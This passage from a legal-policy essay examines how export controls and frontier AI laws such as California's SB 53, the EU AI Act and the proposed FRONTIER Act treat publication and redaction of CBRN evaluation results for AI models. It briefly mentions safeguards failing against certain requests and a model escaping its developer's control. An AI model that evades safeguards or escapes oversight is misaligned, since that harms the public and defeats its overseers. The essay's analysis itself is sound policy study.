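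Section 8 of Britain's Export Control Act 2002 instead limits what ministers can do. They may not make an order that regulates communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. A scientist could use section 8 to challenge an order, but it does not exempt anyone from a valid one. Great Britain also kept an earlier version of the EU rules after Brexit, including the two exemptions.

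Australia has moved closer to the American model. The Australian Government (2023) considered regulating "deemed supplies", its name for deemed exports, as part of a plan for licence-free trade with the United States and Britain. Parliament passed the change in 2024, with one exception for citizens and permanent residents of 25 listed countries and another for fundamental research. The research exception covers basic and applied research whose results the team intends to disclose, or that scientists would ordinarily publish, unless disclosure is restricted for security or defence reasons. In *A missed opportunity*, Walker-Munro (2024) criticised the reform for doing too little to make research itself secure.

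| Jurisdiction | What the exemption protects | Effect of withholding results for security reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States (EAR) | Published information, manuscripts on their way to publication, and results of basic or applied research | The withheld part loses the exemption |
| European Union | Information already public, and basic research without a mainly practical aim | The withheld part is not public, but it may still be basic research |
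| United Kingdom | Scientific communication and publication, against unnecessary ministerial orders | No automatic effect under section 8 |
| Australia | Basic or applied research with results meant for publication | A security restriction on disclosure ends the exception |

### The bird flu papers

The dispute over two H5N1 bird flu papers tested these rules in the United States and Europe. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each produced a virus with H5N1 genes that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

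In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Officials would give those details to scientists and health authorities who needed them. The board could not enforce its advice, but both journals waited while the government looked for a way to share the details.

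Officials could not find a workable way to share the redacted details with selected recipients only. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients, check them and keep the text from leaking, and no international body was ready to do this. If a federal agency distributed the details, members of the public might also have been able to demand them under the Freedom of Information Act. Redaction would have taken the details out of the export control exclusions for published information and fundamental research, so foreign recipients might have needed export licences. Health officials in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt had some of the strongest reasons to want details of the mutations, because bird flu was infecting people there, and none of those countries belonged to the Australia Group.

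In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured full publication after a delay. On 30 March the American board reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It thought that the revised papers gave less immediate help to a malicious reader than it had feared, that the findings could improve surveillance, and that there was no practical middle course. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

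Fouchier also needed an export licence. Dangerous strains of H5N1 were on the EU's control list, and the Dutch government insisted that sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States was an export of technology. He threatened to publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest on 24 April 2012. The government granted it three days later.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court arguing that it had never needed the licence, but in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled against it. The judges decided that the research had a practical aim and so was not basic scientific research. They also rejected the public domain argument, because Fouchier had chosen how to combine known methods and had obtained something new. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about public facts in the hydrogen bomb case. The Haarlem court added that judges should read exemptions narrowly in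 a law meant to stop the spread of weapons.

In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without deciding the main question. The court held that the medical centre no longer had an interest in the case because it had received its licence. European scientists still lack a clear answer on whether they need a licence to submit such a paper abroad. The European public domain exemption applies to information that is already public, whereas the American rule expressly protects a manuscript being sent to a foreign editor.

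### Testing a model with foreign experts

The same issue arises when companies test AI models for CBRN risks, because many of the specialists they want are foreign. In one test, a British specialist might read the model's answer to a question she wrote, then receive the answer key from an American colleague and a copy of the final report. If any of these contains controlled technology, releasing it to her is a deemed export, even if a model generated the text. A company's confidential results are not published, and a model's new combination of public facts may not count as published either.

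Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the rules therefore hinder the testing that protects the public. A licence can take a month or more, while evaluators often finish in weeks, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company could wait for the licence, have only Americans do the testing, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for CBRN risks.

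Americans working alone may also have reason to worry. The EAR prohibit Americans anywhere in the world from providing services they know may help develop biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest testing is clearly different from providing such services, but that researchers might hesitate to do it until the government confirms this.

The argument is stronger for some experts and some information than for others. Most of the specialists in the article's examples come from Canada, Britain and the EU, so under the Australia Group rule they would often not need a licence under the EAR. The ITAR has no such rule, and even its exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents, but the only biological agents it covers are those designed or modified for military use. Both agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years, which a company could obtain before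 its next model is ready. The article names no evaluation that the rules stopped or delayed. OpenAI's complaint is the best evidence of a practical problem, but OpenAI would benefit from looser rules.

Chinese experts face a much higher barrier. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that no comparable EAR exception covers them, each licence application covers only one person, and the policy under the ITAR is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. It also reports that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. It recommends letting most Chinese employees use powerful models while keeping them away from work meant to draw weapons information from the models.

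Export control can also encourage developers to test their models. If a model gives controlled information to foreign users, its developer may be responsible for the export, so the developer has a reason to check beforehand whether the model would do this.

### A restricted test and a public model

The Virology Capabilities Test, which its developers keep off the internet, shows how the rules treat test material. Most of the questions concern general laboratory problems, so they are probably not controlled technology. But if one answer were specific enough to the production of a listed agent, the developers could not treat it as published or as a result they intend to publish. Sending it to an evaluator in Singapore might then need a licence. Posting the whole test online would end the licensing problem but ruin the test.

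If a developer posts model weights for anyone to download and pass on, they should count as published software or technology and fall outside the EAR. If it sends the same weights privately to a foreign evaluator, that exclusion does not apply. Weights currently have no EAR category of their own. A January 2025 rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. A licence would therefore be necessary only if the weights fell under another control or the government imposed a special requirement.

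Publishing a model's weights does not clearly exempt everything the model can produce from export control. An evaluator may spend days getting a useful answer from a downloaded model, and the public does not necessarily have that answer just because anyone else could try to get it. Just Security treats outputs as a separate problem from weights, since an adversary can benefit from a model's answers without having the weights. The safer reading is that a team must assess a sensitive output separately from the weights, and that the output counts as published only once someone publishes it.

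### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security applied export control directly to AI models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, wherever that person was. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*). Its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the requirement on 30 June after negotiations.

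Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. A person who sends a prompt sees only the reply, not the model's weights or source code, and the bureau had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exclusion for published information. That argument looks weak, because the exclusion requires that the public can get the technology itself without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic's customers could buy only answers.

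The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned in Lawfare that such an order could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the danger that prompted it. The order also did nothing about models from other countries. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai publicly released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, as a later Lawfare article noted. The United States would have difficulty establishing jurisdiction over a Chinese model, but an American company that published its weights could claim the exclusion that was of little use to Anthropic.

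### Why publishing can be easier than sharing

Suppose a team's study has an appendix that contains technology controlled under the EAR, and the team wants five vetted specialists to check it: two Americans, a Canadian, a Briton and a Singaporean. The team may have to apply for a licence and wait for the decision before sharing the appendix with the Singaporean. If it instead posts the appendix on an open website, where anyone can read it, the EAR require no licence.

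The expected-harm formula would recommend the reverse, because sharing with five vetted people keeps the number of dangerous readers close to zero, while publication maximizes it. The contrast is less clear under the ITAR. In a 2015 proposal that it never finalized, the State Department said that people need its approval before putting technical data on the internet.

Exempting publication while controlling private sharing can reasonably be defended. A licence requirement for publishing would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Export control is also meant to deny particular countries an advantage, and a licence for one reader serves little purpose once everybody can read the same thing. Private sharing deserves more attention because critics cannot see it. It often comes with answers to questions and practical help, which may be more useful to a weapons programme than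 a paper. If the law exempted any sharing that a company called careful, companies could use that label to sell controlled know-how abroad.

A clear rule is also practical, because scientists can tell whether something is on a public website more easily than officials can tell whether it is dangerous. It protects research that embarrasses the government or an AI company, because neither can stop publication merely by calling the research hazardous.

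But the defence of the exemption relies on some other control for the rare result that nobody should publish. In the 1985 directive, that control was classification. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes most privately funded studies of commercial chatbots. For those studies, the authors decide whether to publish, withhold or share the results with a limited group, and export control creates the most legal difficulty for limited sharing.

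No team is known to have published sensitive material just to avoid a licence. Licensing is more likely to lead cautious teams to share only with Americans, or with nobody. The bird flu case is better evidence of a real drawback, because licensing was an obstacle to a restricted release and full publication followed. But it was only one of several obstacles, and many of the board's members had come to favour publication for scientific reasons.

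### Proposed repairs

Bloomfield and colleagues want the two agencies to begin by issuing guidance that confirms good-faith evaluation is not assistance to a weapons programme, explains which licences evaluators should use, and sets fixed deadlines for decisions. This is the easiest proposal to support because it would cost little and would not permit any new transfer of information. It would also help smaller evaluators, who are less able to pay lawyers to interpret the rules.

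Their second proposal is a safe harbour that combines an EAR licence exception with a matching ITAR exemption. Approved organisations could test models with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The conditions might include screening staff, limiting participants to low-risk countries, keeping records and accepting audits. They also want the agencies to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, since companies usually test for all of these risks together. Nuclear work would need further coordination, because the Department of Energy has its own export rules for nuclear technology and the Atomic Energy Act would still apply to restricted data.

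Just Security proposes that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip makers already use to set out who may see controlled information and how the firm checks them. An AI company's plan would need to log prompts and answers, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Companies can start without new legislation, but a plan does not replace a licence where the law requires one.

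These proposals mainly cover testing models before or after release. They would do less for a university that publishes its findings and wants to share a sensitive appendix with foreign scientists checking its work, because sharing the appendix is neither an evaluation nor an improvement to a safeguard. The university might also not be an approved organisation. To cover such sharing, the agencies would have to extend the safe harbour to the verification of published research, with the same checks on who receives the material.

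## Public disclosure under frontier AI laws

Export controls can bar a developer from sharing what it knows about CBRN weapons, but newer laws require the largest developers to publish some of that knowledge. In California, a developer's duties can depend on what scientists have already published.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

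Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must address catastrophic risk, by summarising their risk assessments and the results and stating how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

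These companies must also publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. The law largely lets them decide what the framework contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could probably comply by publishing a paragraph that says it tested a model for biological risk and found the model below the company's threshold.

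A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes detailed promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

California receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

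An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators dropped that provision as one of several changes to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

### What a developer may black out

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

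The law does not require anyone to check the redactions. A developer does not have to send the state an unredacted copy or get an official's approval for what it removes. The attorney general could challenge a redaction in court as unnecessary, and the five-year rule should ensure that the evidence still exists. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a passage that nobody outside the company has read.

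### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact the safety protocols they published, but gave state officials access to everything except what federal law required developers to redact. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

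The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups Illinois' SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws that a proposed federal act is meant to displace.

### Europe's reports to the regulator

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they do not have to publish their CBRN tests.

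Any duty to publish those tests comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories assess four specified systemic risks, including CBRN. They send the AI Office an unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summarised versions only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

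That condition could justify publishing very little, because a company can argue that telling the AI Office is enough to manage the risk. But an AI Office official who has the full report can see what the company removed from the summary, which a Californian official ordinarily cannot do. The Code is voluntary, though a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

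### The European exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models, "including their output", developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This is a research exemption, not a publication exemption, despite the mention of output, because it only limits the scope of the AI Act itself.

The AI Act exempts a small biology model that a university builds for its own experiments, along with any results the university publishes in a paper. The paper remains subject to all other laws, including European export control, under which Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript counted as controlled technology. The exemption does not cover a commercial chatbot that the university tests.

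Publishing a model can end its research exemption. A university that posts its model for anyone to use for any purpose will have difficulty claiming that the model exists solely for research. The Act also requires people who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose that they used AI, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule is about disclosing authorship and does not address hazardous content.

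The Act has little need for a publication exemption because it doesn't forbid scientists from publishing findings about AI and weapons. A European scientist worried about publishing such a paper should check export control and terrorism law first.

### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national system with more checks. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 but adds cyber weapons to the CBRN clause.

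Under the bill, every frontier developer would have to publish information about its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, whatever its revenue. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could delay its report until a wider release, if it gave the report to the government in the meantime. Larger companies would face two kinds of outside review:

- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework.
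- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and taken more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. This organisation would report at least every six months.

A developer that redacted a publication would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general considered a redaction in a licensed assessor's report too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report in private.

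The provisions on annual audits are less consistent. One clause requires the developer to send the government a redacted copy of the audit report, and another lets officials request the report in redacted form, but the general rule on redactions seems to require an unredacted copy of it. Congress would need to settle which rule applies, because audits are a much weaker check if developers can redact the reports before the regulator sees them.

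The bill has not become law. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

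In November 2026 Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as a private draft that the company had shared with members of Congress, and one of several competing proposals. It would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and it would override some state laws on risk disclosure. Baker Botts notes that the draft borrows language from California's recent laws, so it may include a version of California's exclusion for public information.

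| Law or proposal | What the public sees about catastrophic risk | What only officials see | Who can check a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Framework, and summaries of assessments and results | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | The attorney general, by going to court |
| EU AI Act and Code | Summaries, if needed to manage the risk | Full framework and model report | The AI Office, which has the originals |
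| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Framework, assessment results and redacted outside reports | Unredacted publications, internal-use summaries and incident reports | The Under Secretary, and auditors with access to the originals |

### The public-availability exclusion

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a frontier model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible". The public version must have "a substantially similar form" and come from "a source other than a foundation model". Under the law, a foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size trained on broad data.

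SB 53's forerunner, SB 1047, had a similar clause. That bill would have imposed much heavier duties on developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a model covered by the bill. SB 53 changed the test in two ways:

- SB 1047 asked whether an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. SB 53 omits the ordinary person and asks instead whether the public version has a similar form. A result in an obscure journal might fail the older test and pass the newer one.
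- SB 1047 would have let a developer point to a smaller model that the bill did not cover. SB 53 does not let a developer rely on any foundation model, large or small.

The clause was added late to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the changes made to accommodate opponents, and says it covers information in "substantially the same form" as a public source. That wording suggests the information must closely match the source, though a committee's summary does not bind a court.

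Such a clause is reasonable because a law about the dangers of AI should concentrate on what AI adds, and a model that reproduces a textbook may add very little. Lewis and colleagues applied the same principle to published research. But the exclusion is all or nothing, so information that a patient specialist could find in a library may count the same as information that anybody could find in a minute.

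The exclusion affects more than the assessment, because the definition of "catastrophic risk" also determines what a large developer must summarise and what it may not make misleading statements about. Even an actual attack might not be reportable as the result of a catastrophic risk if the model contributed only public information.

A developer that decides a risk falls within the exclusion can also leave it out of the report without saying so, because the law no longer requires the developer to discuss it. If the developer instead redacts a paragraph, it has to say that it did so and why.

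### A published method and a model that repeats it

Suppose a virology team publishes an open-access paper on how to diagnose and fix problems with a laboratory step that often fails. The step would be useful to someone making a biological weapon. A year later, a large AI developer finds that its new model gives users the same help. The developer argues that the risk no longer counts because the paper has made the information public.

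The argument is strongest if the model only repeats the paper. An answer that lists the same causes and remedies in the same order is very likely to be in a substantially similar form. The legal test does not depend on whether publishing the paper was wise or whether many people have read it.

The developer's case for the exclusion gets weaker as the model provides more help. The paper is written for specialists, whereas the model can explain the method to a beginner and use the beginner's answers and photographs to suggest what went wrong. The developer will argue that "form" refers to the content, which is the same. The state can reply that the legislature would not have needed to mention form if only content mattered. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a narrow reading of the exclusion.

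Studies of uplift support the state's factual claims. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could use the internet but not models did far worse on the virology test than those with models. Some of that gap arose because some answers were not online. But a developer cannot show that its model provides no uplift merely by showing that the facts are available elsewhere, because people may be unable to find or use them.

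The words "expert-level assistance" create another difficulty for the developer, because the exclusion covers information and assistance is broader. A tutor who helps a student apply a published method does more than the publisher did. That help can be expert-level even though anyone can look the method up. Surgeons publish their techniques, for example, but performing the operation still requires an expert. If the developer argued that help with a published method is not expert-level, it would confuse how advanced the help is with how secret the method is.

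Even a successful argument would remove only one part of the risk. For example, a model might give expert-level help with 12 of the 20 difficult steps in a weapons project. If the paper covers one of those 12, the developer must still assess the model's help with the other 11. The developer could also make the more ordinary argument that help with a single step does not materially contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people.

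The case is harder if 12 papers by different teams each cover one of the 12 steps. All the information is then public in some sense, but no single document connects it. SB 53 refers to "a source", which suggests that one source must have the information in a similar form. But California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural, so this wording is not decisive. Judge Warren ruled against *The Progressive* on a similar question, finding that a combination of public facts could be new. A Californian court might reason the same way, and it would be right to, because combining scattered facts is one of the main things a model adds.

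If the paper appears after the model's release, the developer could not have relied on it in the original report but might rely on it for the next model. The exclusion contains no requirement about who published the information, so a developer could in theory publish a method itself and then cite its own publication. No developer is known to have tried this, and a court would probably resist it.

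### When the paper only quotes a model

Suppose instead that the team got the method by asking the developer's model how to fix the failed step, then published the answer in a paper warning that the model is dangerous. The developer then cites that paper to claim that the information is public.

On a literal reading the developer may be right. The test is whether the information is accessible "from a source other than a foundation model", and a journal is such a source. But the word "otherwise" suggests that the public must be able to get the information independently of the model. It also seems clear that legislators excluded foundation models as sources so that one AI company could not excuse its model by pointing to another's. A journal that copies out a model's answer changes only how the answer reaches the public.

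The second reading is better, because the first would let a safety paper cancel the developer's duty to report the risk that the paper had found. Courts might not adopt it, though, since they usually begin with the ordinary meaning of the words. The case becomes even harder if the scientists test the model's answer in the laboratory and publish the results, because they have then confirmed the method themselves and the paper looks much more like an independent source.

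Publishing a model's answers on a dangerous subject may give its developer an argument for leaving them out of its risk assessment, because they are then publicly accessible. This gives research teams a reason for care that has little to do with attackers. Reporting only the finding, such as a score of 40%, avoids the problem because it does not make any of the answers public. A team can also avoid it by sharing the answers only with vetted people.

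The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the same exclusion, and its CBRN clause adds a second test by covering only "assistance that is not publicly available". The clause omits the words "expert-level", which makes it stricter than SB 53 in one way, because even basic help would count if the public could not get it elsewhere. Because the test is about assistance, a developer would also have to show that the public can already get comparable help, which a printed method may not provide.

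The clause is weaker in another way because it does not require the assistance to be available from something other than a foundation model. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same help to anyone who asks, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available. The first company to release a dangerous model would have to report the risk, but every later company could cite that model to argue that it need not report. A court might prevent this by reading the clause together with the exclusion, but Congress could fix it more reliably by adding the missing requirement.

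A developer may have little reason to rely on these arguments. Companies already publish more in their system cards than SB 53 requires, and their frameworks often use broader tests, such as Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. A company that has adopted such a threshold in its SB 53 framework must follow it. The exclusion would matter most for a company that wanted to do only the minimum.

### What a good public report contains

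Since SB 53 asks only for summaries, the quality of a report depends on standards from outside the law. One of them is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. It is a voluntary checklist and template for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It asks a developer to explain:

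- what danger each test is relevant to, and what score would cause concern;
- how the test was built and graded, with an example question;
- which version of the model the company tested, and whether its safeguards were switched on;
- how the model performed, how uncertain that result is, and how well people did on the same test;
- how the results led to the company's conclusion about risk.

The request that companies state what score would cause concern would address thezvi's complaint that the boundary of Anthropic's CB-2 level is unclear. Readers who know the threshold in advance can tell whether the company followed it or changed it.

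Very little on this list would help an attacker. The number of questions, the uncertainty in a score and the qualifications of the human experts contain no information about making a weapon. The example question is the main exception, and a developer can choose a harmless one that shows the style and difficulty of the rest. An account of how testers got the best performance from the model could also be hazardous if it explained how to get past safeguards, but the developer can leave that out and still report that the safeguards were off.

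STREAM distinguishes dangerous test content from information about the quality of the test, which companies can easily conflate when they cite safety as a reason for brevity. A report can withhold every dangerous question and answer and still describe the quality of the test in detail, so safety does not explain why a report would say only that a model "did not cross our threshold."

A company can meet every item in the standard with a badly chosen test, and readers have to trust that the example question is typical. The standard covers only chemical and biological evaluations, while SB 53's definition also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

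### From silence to a full report

In 2026, proposals for outside assessment moved beyond short tests before a release towards assessors who stay with a company and see its internal records. The licensed organisations in the FRONTIER Act would work this way. An embedded assessor learns far more than an ordinary tester, so the question of how much to publish becomes more important. The possibilities run from nothing to everything:

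1. *Silence.* The assessor reports to the company, or to the company and the government, and the public does not learn that the assessment took place.
2. *The fact of an assessment.* The public learns who did it and when, but not the result.
3. *The conclusion.* The assessor states whether the risk is acceptable, without giving reasons.
4. *A reasoned summary.* The assessor explains the main findings, the methods in outline and any limits on its access.
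5. *A redacted report.* The public gets the document itself, with gaps and a reason for each kind of gap.
6. *The full report.* Nothing is missing.

Disclosing nothing fully protects hazardous detail and encourages a company to be frank with its assessor. It also makes the assessment useless to the public, who cannot tell a clean result from a bad one that the company ignored. The second and third steps have a subtler problem, because a company can advertise the assessment and gain credibility for its product from the assessor's name while readers cannot judge how thorough the assessment was.

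SB 53 requires little more than the second step for outside evaluators, because a large developer must state how far they were involved but can summarise the results in its own words. SecureBio's summary of testing GPT-6.2 Astra reached the fourth step. The FRONTIER Act would require publication of a summary and the redacted report (the fifth step) within 30 days of the developer receiving the report.

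Because of those 30 days, the report might not become public until after the model's release, as happened with SecureBio's summary. Under the bill, however, the government would get each assessor's report when the developer does, and could act on it before it is published.

Publishing the full report is seldom the right choice for CBRN risks, because a thorough assessment of safeguards will describe how they fail, and an embedded assessor may have read conversations that contain real technical help. The fourth step seems the least a public assessment should provide, because it lets readers judge the conclusion and see whether the company restricted the assessor's access. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to describe any material restriction on their access in their reports. Without that description, a finding of "no serious problems" could mean only that the company showed the assessor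 very little.

### Redaction as a cover for embarrassment

A developer can claim that publishing an embarrassing result would endanger the public. Outside experts who could dispute this have not seen the result, and the developer can also claim that explaining the redaction would be dangerous. SB 53 partly allows for this, since it requires developers to describe their redactions only as far as the concerns behind them permit.

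Companies are most tempted to redact a finding when publishing it would be both risky and embarrassing. Suppose a test finds that a model's safeguards fail on one request in five. Publishing the exact wording that defeated them would be hazardous, while publishing the failure rate would mostly embarrass the company, although it might also encourage attackers. To redact the rate under SB 53, the company would need to argue that this was necessary for public safety or one of the other listed reasons. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also let developers redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which a company could claim covers almost any finding about a safeguard.

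Regulators who see the unredacted original can catch this kind of abuse. The European Code and the FRONTIER Act both give them that access, but SB 53 does not for published reports. Even if officials rarely use the access, a company has less to gain from a bad redaction when it knows an official may compare the two versions. But access helps only if the regulator has staff who can tell dangerous details from embarrassing ones. Officials may also prefer secrecy, since a public failure can embarrass the regulator too.

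Auditors are a second check. The FRONTIER Act would give them unredacted material, bar auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibit payment that depends on the result. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again would have some reason to be lenient. For the annual audits, the developer could also require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. This would protect dangerous information but make it harder for an auditor to prove later what a document contained.

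Employees are the third check, and may be the most important one in California, because they have read what the company redacted. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An unnecessary redaction would be a violation, so an employee who reasonably believed the company was hiding a bad score could report it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

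SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law does not protect leaks to journalists. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

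The public-availability exclusion also affects SB 53's whistleblower protections. An employee who reports that a model gives dangerous help may be told that the information was already public, so the help doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which should cover an honest mistake about the exclusion. But a cautious employee might stay silent rather than test that in court.

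Federal whistleblower protection is uncertain. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would establish whistleblower protections, but Rep. Trahan's office lists no such section in its summary of the bill. The sponsors split their draft into 11 bills, so the protections may be in another one. Anthropic's draft would include them, according to Baker Botts.

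Together, these checks answer the objection reasonably well, because an employee can alert a regulator, who then compares the two versions. In California, an employee can alert the state and a lawsuit is possible, but there is no auditor and no routine access to the originals. The objection is therefore strongest against California's law, which is the American law already in force.

### Can a government compel the disclosure?

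The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech, so a developer could challenge the duty to publish. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court saw the reports as facts about a product or as opinions on a disputed subject.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. A safety test result seems to fit that description. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The court thought the law made companies take positions on controversial questions.

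That year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Those assessments were for the state rather than the public, so a legislature cannot avoid the First Amendment simply by making a report confidential.

A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions about whether its model might cause a catastrophe. California has several good replies. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and reach its own conclusions. The disclosures concern the physical danger of the company's product, not the merits of its users' lawful speech. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than the state had in the social media case, and the redaction rule lets companies withhold secrets. The duty to publish test results therefore seems fairly safe from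 this challenge, but the duty to describe how the company "approaches" risk is more vulnerable because it asks for something closer to a statement of views.

xAI has tested a similar argument against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a preliminary ruling about training data, so it offers California some encouragement but does not settle the question for reports on catastrophic risk.

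If a court struck down one of SB 53's duties, the rest of the law could survive, because the legislature made its provisions severable. The whistleblower rules would be the easiest to keep, since they protect people who choose to speak and do not compel the company to publish anything.

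## The arguments for and against an exemption

SB 53 and similar laws make AI companies publish. A publication exemption would instead protect people who choose to publish, and the argument for one has four premises:

1. Governments need evidence of whether AI models can help someone make a CBRN weapon.
2. Evidence that outsiders cannot check is weak.
3. Without legal protection, some researchers will keep such evidence to themselves.
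4. Scholarly writing adds less danger than silence would.

The case for an exemption depends on all four conditions being true. An exemption achieves nothing if researchers would publish without it, and it does harm if their papers help attackers more than they help everyone else.

### The need for evidence

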